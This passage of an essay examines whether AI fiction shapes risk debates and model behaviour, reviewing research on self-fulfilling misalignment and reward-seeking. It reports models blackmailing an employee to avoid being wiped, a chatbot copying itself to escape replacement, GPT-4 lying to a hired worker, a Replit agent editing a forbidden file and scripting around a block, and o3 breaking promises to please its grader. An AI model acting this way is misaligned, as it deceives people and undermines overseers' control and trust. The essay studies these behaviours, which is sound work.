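The last concession is that some researchers expect AI to fail in other ways. Paul Christiano opens *What failure looks like* (2019) by rejecting the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. In his first scenario, people get better at achieving whatever they can measure, and things slowly go wrong. In his second, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence, which can end in a sudden breakdown. Dylan Matthews based a Vox article on these scenarios,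 headlined with the claim that AI disaster won't look like the Terminator and will be "creepier". According to skluug, Matthews took "influence" to mean persuading people. In reply to a comment about the article, Christiano wrote that he considered controlling the military a central example of influence, and that his second scenario "really is more like Terminator".

In a follow-up post, skluug withdrew the charge that denying the likeness is "fundamentally dishonest". Similarity is partly a matter of judgment, and a busy listener may dismiss an idea that sounds silly before hearing the argument. skluug also accepted that the first post should have dealt with the killer robots. Commenters had pointed out that the films spend hours on people beating machines in physical fights, which suggests that the danger lies in the androids. skluug still preferred a misleading picture to a comparison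 with Philip Morris, which might leave listeners with no picture.

### The film people remember

Yglesias grants that people who saw the films once, twenty years ago, mostly remember Arnold Schwarzenegger getting into fights. Some people who write about the films also misremember them. skluug points out that Matthews wrongly says humans built Skynet to slaughter people, and Matthews, apparently, admits in a reply under the post that he hadn't seen the film in a while. Kendall-Taylor (2026), in *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, describes *Terminator 2* as a film in which robots "get revenge on humans for trying to control them". If people who publish articles about these films remember a machine built for slaughter or a revenge plot, plenty of listeners probably do too. In that case, skluug can be right about Skynet while Piper is right about what her audience would imagine.

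The robots are also easy to dismiss. Butterick, in *Domination*, quotes a US congressman who argued for light regulation because AI's possible harms don't include "an army of evil robots rising up". Butterick agrees that the army is outlandish, since a hostile machine would have more efficient ways to fight than manufacturing humanoid soldiers. He calls the assumption that it would build them the "Skynet fallacy". Refuting that assumption doesn't refute the claim that a machine might harm people by a more efficient method.

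Kendall-Taylor runs the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to communicate about public issues. After rogue OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, he says, policymakers talked about the agents as if they were characters from *Terminator 2*, with emotions and motives. He worries that such talk leads people to propose keeping the agents out or punishing them, when they should be regulating the companies. He also thinks that stories of unavoidable apocalypse make people give up. He would rather tell the public that AI is a product that people make and lawmakers can control.

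He reports that his team has studied American attitudes since 2022 and found messages that shift thinking across party lines. But the article doesn't describe the study design or give results, so readers can't tell how large the shifts were or whether mentioning the film made any difference. He also cites a Gallup poll in which 47% of adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. The poll shows that young adults' views of AI have worsened, but there could be many reasons for that besides films.

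For a fairly simple direct test, researchers could give two randomly chosen groups the same explanation of AI risk, mention *The Terminator* to only one, and compare how worried each group is and which policies it supports. Skluug, Yglesias and Kendall-Taylor don't cite any experiment like this. Two of skluug's readers had different views of the comparison, and both could be right about the people they talk to. One found that the film made the danger feel more real to people without making it less plausible, while the other expected the comparison to put off engineers and policy staff.

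### What Victor owed the creature

People who recommend *Frankenstein*, as Luzzi does, often don't mean it as a forecast, and several want makers to learn from Victor's conduct. According to The New Atlantis, the French sociologist Bruno Latour blamed Victor in 2012 for abandoning his creature and concluded that "we must care for our technologies as we do our children". Patricca later blamed Victor for the same thing. The Hastings Center's *In New Frankenstein Edition, Hastings Scholar Asks* describes an essay by its research director, Josephine Johnston, on what scientists and engineers owe to their creations and how responsible they are for the harm those creations do.

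Yudkowsky's objection has less force here, because a reader can judge Victor's conduct without treating him as a historical case. But that judgment applies to AI developers only if their situation resembles his, which depends partly on the creation's motive. If an AI harms people out of indifference, parental affection from its developers would not fix that.

Greenbaum (2025), a law professor, gives a version of the argument in *Fight AI's Frankenstein fate* that better accounts for this difference. He also thinks Shelley's lesson is about creators who abandon their creations, but his remedy is a set of rules similar to those for medicines, with training standards, structured testing and continuous surveillance, which he thinks must be mandatory. Testing can reveal a misspecified objective as well as a grudge. It would work less well on the AI that Yudkowsky and colleagues worry about, which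 pretends to be benevolent until it is powerful.

### Stories on both sides

Sceptics also refer to fiction, but as a reason not to worry. Wilks (2017), in *Will There Be Superintelligence and Would It Hate Us?*, complains that Bostrom's book rests on an unsubstantiated hypothesis that "belongs more to science fiction than AI". Howard, in *Apocalyptomania*, says that an obsession with a "fictional AI apocalypse" gets in the way of rational thinking.

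Yudkowsky's rule applies equally to people who dismiss the risk, since a film is not evidence either way about whether machines will kill people. He told Harris about researchers who reject the idea of a deceptive AI as a Hollywood plot, because nobody would bother to teach an AI to deceive. He answered that nobody would have to, because an AI able to figure out how people work would realize that they give more resources to a machine they believe is nice.

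Wilks and Howard also make arguments that don't depend on the label. Wilks says that Bostrom's book contains little about technical developments in AI, which would be a fair criticism of any technology forecast. Howard expected AI to remain specialized because customers want tools for particular tasks. That prediction has held up poorly, since the companies behind ChatGPT and its rivals now sell general-purpose models.

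Yudkowsky also argues from invented cases. He asked Harris to imagine Omega, a being from another dimension that pays humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip. People would get very good at making paperclips, and they would still grow food and do research so that they could make more. If a civilization could do this for pay, he argues, a machine could do it just as well for the sake of the paperclips. The argument doesn't require Omega to exist. It supports the orthogonality thesis fairly well, but it doesn't show how often training would produce such a machine.

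*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies far more heavily on invented stories. One of its three parts is a story about a fictional AI called Sable, and nearly all the remaining chapters open with a parable or are themselves stories. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that this makes the argument hard to pin down. In the chapter meant to explain why training will go wrong, they count about 800 words of conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 about an imaginary AI named Mink, and they find practically no empirical research. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company that they say critics accuse of helping to destroy the world, so they have a stake in the dispute.

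Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if people tried to enslave baby dragons, it would hardly matter how slowly the dragons grew, because they would roast their keepers once mature. Barnett and colleagues are especially scornful of this analogy. They reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether their growth rate would matter. In 2007, Yudkowsky had made much the same point about Vinge's character. The analogy can illustrate Yudkowsky's view that safety measures which work on a weak AI may fail on a strong one, but it isn't evidence for it.

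A commenter on a repost of the article replied that some dangerous behavior may not appear until systems are very capable, and that it is already concerning if a person can describe a workable strategy for a system to deceive its trainers. That is reasonable, but like Omega, it shows only that something is possible.

Barnett and colleagues have their own parable, in which a coworker brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence. They think the same goes for AI models that seem friendly. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the friendliness weak evidence, because developers trained the models repeatedly until they sounded friendly. The cookie story is persuasive because readers already know a lot about coworkers, including that hardly any of them are poisoners. Nobody has comparable experience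 with superintelligent machines, so Barnett and colleagues are assuming part of what they need to show. Their demand for evidence from real models is harder to answer with another story.

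## Whether language models act like the machines in the stories

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay was about how films affect human audiences. Language models also learn from text that includes the same stories. A story about Skynet isn't evidence of how a real machine will behave, but training a language model on that story might change how the model behaves.

*Self-fulfilling misalignment* is the hypothesis that models behave badly partly because their training text describes AI behaving badly. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a small experiment that shows how this could happen. Researchers trained a model on lines like "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

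Something similar has happened by accident. Anthropic reported that during training, its Claude 4 model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI, probably because it had learned from transcripts researchers published. Anthropic had to take extra steps to remove the behavior. But those transcripts came from safety research, so the case doesn't show that novels and films have the same effect. Alexander Turner, who studies the question at Google DeepMind, told Transformer that the problem is still "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real.

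### Blackmail at an invented company

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models from several developers faced ethical dilemmas in fictional settings. In the best-known test, an AI that reads a company's email learns that an employee called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the AI. Models sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle called off the wipe.

*Teaching Claude Why*, a follow-up by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), quotes the kind of reasoning that models often gave before the blackmail. The model's main goal in the example is to serve American interests, and its reasoning includes the point that being decommissioned "would permanently end that capability". It contains no complaint about how Kyle has treated the model. Of the three reasons for harm, this is clearly a threat and not hatred. However, the written reasoning may not be what drove the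 choice, and the test's designers put the goal in the prompt.

The science writer Amanda Gefter thinks that details like this tend to disappear when people retell such experiments. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), she looks at a story the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told on television, in which GPT-4 couldn't solve a captcha puzzle, so it hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him about having a vision impairment. According to the transcripts, researchers had told the model to hire someone, given it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a credit card, and prompted it when it lost track of the task. The model did come up with the lie without being told to. The magazine later corrected its account of how people had guided the model.

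Gefter also checked a story told by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton about a chatbot that copied itself to another server when researchers said they would replace it. In the transcripts she read, the researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and had said that "nothing else matters". They had also given it an email explaining how it might copy itself. Hinton told her that he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's report on Claude 4.

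Her corrections are a good reason to doubt that these models spontaneously developed a will to live. They are weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, which applies just as well to a machine protecting a goal that people gave it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Gefter interviewed, rejects that idea too. She points out that a person fetching coffee doesn't first try to seize the world's resources. But people care about many things besides coffee, and a prompt saying that nothing else matters tells the model to care only about its goal. Tests like this can show what a model does when told to pursue one goal above everything else, but not how often it would act that way under ordinary instructions.

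### Whether science fiction taught them to do it

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic investigated why Claude 4 had blackmailed people in tests. They considered whether its training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, and concluded that the main problem was too little safety training for situations like the tests, where the model could act by itself using software tools. Nearly all of its safety training had consisted of ordinary chats. They think that in this unfamiliar situation the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way its pretraining text suggested an AI would.

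One of their results fits this explanation well. In a test where the AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. Safety training had attached good behavior to the character called Claude, and apparently less of it carried over to other characters. The model still misbehaved fairly often when the prompt called it Claude.

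The researchers then tried changing the model's expectations about AI. They trained it on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, and on fictional stories in which AIs behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

This shows that stories can change what a model does, but not that science fiction caused the blackmail. The researchers call science fiction the most likely source of the model's expectations, but they didn't train a model without it to check. Another remedy worked even better. They trained a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice, and its average rate of misbehavior across three tests fell from 22% to nearly zero. That result doesn't show that bad advice caused the blackmail, and the same reasoning applies to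 the stories.

A more direct test is to change the text a model is trained on from the beginning. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. They trained one version on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more on ordinary text plus a large set of artificial documents, about 1% of the total. In one version's documents AIs behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well.

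The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the AI's own values. Some of the scenarios closely matched the artificial documents. The others came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The models chose the bad action this often:

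| Training text | Matched scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behavior added | 9% | 6% |

The good documents had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook scenarios. The bad documents raised the rate by only six points on the matched scenarios and not at all on the others. A model that picked at random would score 50%, so even the model trained on the bad documents didn't consistently choose as a villain would. After post-training, that model behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text.

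The filtered model is the best evidence that existing text about AI does some harm. But the filter removed news and research about AI as well as passages about characters like HAL, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing the fiction. Tice and colleagues also tried training models on long stories with good AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion. These stories helped much less than documents about AIs making high-stakes decisions. Tice and colleagues suggest that too much of the stories was plot and scenery, or that their models were too small to generalize from gentle stories to dangerous situations.

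OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same kind of documents on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy of the model on documents about good AIs, one on documents about bad AIs, and one on neither. It then trained all three on tasks such as mathematics and coding using reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good answers.

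On the multiple-choice scenarios from the earlier study, the copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. On most tests of realistic conversation, the copy trained on good AIs did no better than the one trained on bad AIs. It did better on the blackmail test but worse on another. When the copies carried out tasks by themselves, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

Both kinds of documents seemed to help in the conversation tests, where the two copies trained on them did at least as well on every test as the copy trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about the subject may have made good behavior easier to learn, or may have helped the models detect that they were being tested. Either explanation would be hard to reconcile with a simple theory that stories about bad machines make models behave badly. However, OpenAI used only one set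 of documents, added it late in training and left out safety training. All three copies had also gone through ordinary pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer removed science fiction from the pretraining data.

### A reply from people who write the stories

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI development can end in disaster. Some readers told the group to stop publishing such scenarios in case a future AI imitated them. The group replies in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, written when Claude 4 was current, that post-training matters much more than pretraining. Claude mostly behaves like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like the Terminator. It even seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, which most people writing on the internet don't.

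The group also discusses an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on fake documents saying that Claude cheats at tasks. This made Claude cheat more, but almost any later training aimed at its behavior removed most of the effect. The group argues that one more story makes hardly any difference among the thousands that already exist, and that companies could filter their training data if the problem turned out to be serious. It adds that if bad stories do produce bad AI, that would be good news, because a million stories about friendly AI should then produce the opposite. Tice and colleagues later found something like this in their small models.

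Claude 4 is an awkward example for this argument because Anthropic also had to explain that model's blackmail. Both accounts could be partly right. Post-training may determine what a model does in familiar situations, while characters from pretraining influence what it does in new ones. A commenter under the post made roughly this objection. If it is right, the stories would matter most in situations that developers failed to anticipate, which they also have the least chance to test.

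### Siding with the grader

The AI Futures Project expects trouble mainly from reinforcement learning, because a model rewarded for succeeding at tasks may come to treat everything else as an obstacle. It gives the example of an AI agent at the software company Replit. The agent was instructed not to edit a certain file, but it did so anyway because that was the easiest way to solve its problem. When Replit blocked its access, it wrote a script to get around the block, and then tried to persuade users to make the edit.

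Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this possibility more carefully in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Reinforcement learning needs a *grader*, usually an automated process that scores each attempt. A model could learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, nobody can tell from the model's behavior which it has learned.

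To separate them, the researchers gave copies of OpenAI's o3 model different beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. For another copy, they swapped the two preferences. The documents described only what each side wanted, not how AI models respond, so that the copies couldn't imitate a character.

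Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, in a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. The researchers ran the test on versions of o3 saved early and late in its reinforcement learning:

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader favored finishing | Broke promise when grader favored honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
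| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often after learning that the grader favored finishing as it had before reading any documents. Learning that the grader favored honesty made it honest, even though, according to its documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

The same pattern appeared with choices with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and even invented European laws. When the documents put two of these other authorities in conflict, the model's preferences changed much less, so training doesn't seem to have made it more obedient in general.

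This is the best evidence so far for the kind of machine the critics describe. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an example, the late version's reasoning notes that leadership treats any broken promise as a serious failure. It then notes that its answers are usually graded on whether the tests pass, and it breaks the promise. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that an AI will know what people want without caring about it. The harm is closest to a side effect, since the model shows no hostility toward the supervisor and gives the supervisor's trust little weight in its choice.

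The evidence does not yet show a model behaving like the paperclip machine. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of o3 that had received no safety training, mostly on coding. The trend was clear on some of the coding tests and mixed on others. A model that acts to get good grades might also be fairly harmless while its grader is accurate and somebody is watching. The researchers worry about what it would do with a flawed grader or none at all, and they mention that in an extreme case it might try to take control of the grading.

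### Looking for hatred

There is much less evidence that models harm people out of something like hatred. It is most likely to be found in *emergent misalignment*, where developers train a well-behaved model on a narrow kind of unsafe material and it then misbehaves much more broadly. OpenAI tests for this by checking for harmful advice, security holes in code and statements about seeking power. One possible explanation is that the narrow training pushes the model toward a villainous character it learned in pretraining, because a villain would do all of these things.

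If so, a model that has read a lot about good AIs might resist the change. Tice and colleagues tested this and found that it didn't help. Their models were small, so the result doesn't rule out the explanation, but it is disappointing for anyone who hopes that better stories will be enough.

They also gave their models a personality test that measures traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. One question asks whether it would be all right to destroy somebody's business as payback, a motive similar to that of Frankenstein's creature. The model with the lowest scores on these traits had been trained on filtered web text plus the documents about badly behaved AIs, so those documents don't seem to have made it vengeful.

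Researchers can also look inside a model for something like an emotion. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic's summary, for each of 171 emotions they had the model write short stories about characters who experience it, then fed the stories back into the model and recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with the emotion. They then checked that each pattern was strongest on other texts that clearly involved the same emotion.

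One pattern, labelled "Desperate", grew stronger when the model kept failing a coding task it could pass only by cheating. The technology news site The Decoder describes desperation as pushing the model toward shortcuts, and reports a similar effect in a blackmail test of an early version of the model. The released version rarely blackmails anyone.

These findings complicate Yudkowsky's 2001 argument about resentment, because this model has at least learned patterns that represent human feelings. Whether it feels anything is a separate question. Desperation is also a different motive from resentment. A desperate machine may harm whoever blocks its goal, so it belongs with the machines that respond to a threat.

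### Playing the part

A model that blackmails Kyle because it is continuing a story may not resent him, or anything else, but he gets the same email as he would from a model that did. Mitchell, who is sceptical of most claims about scheming AI, told Quanta Magazine that systems with access to somebody's bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

The difference between playing a character and pursuing a stable goal matters more when developers try to prevent the behavior. A character depends on cues, and Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when it lost its own name. Developers might be able to remove a bad character by changing the prompt or the training text. If a model has a stable goal that people threaten, it should try to protect that goal under any name. But a character that appears only in response to certain cues is easy to miss, because testers may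 never use those cues while one of the model's millions of users does.

A model playing Frankenstein's creature might also respond to kindness as the creature would. In a similar spirit, Kutasov and colleagues generated about 12,000 stories in which characters show good mental health, for instance by setting healthy boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to their other training documents cut misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

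Treating a machine's mental health looks like the anthropomorphism that Yudkowsky and Soares reject, but it is more reasonable for a system that learned its characters from human writing, because those characters have human psychology. The researchers aren't sure the psychology helped, and think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

An experiment like the one on o3 could test for a grievance more directly. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents in which people mistreat AI systems and another on documents in which people treat them well, with neither set describing how the systems respond. They could then give both copies a chance to sabotage their operators. An indifferent model should act the same either way, unless the mistreatment also threatened its goal. A model that resents people should behave worse after training on the mistreatment documents,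 but so should a model that is only playing a resentful character. Researchers couldn't tell those two apart from this experiment, but either would give developers a practical reason to care how people treat the model.
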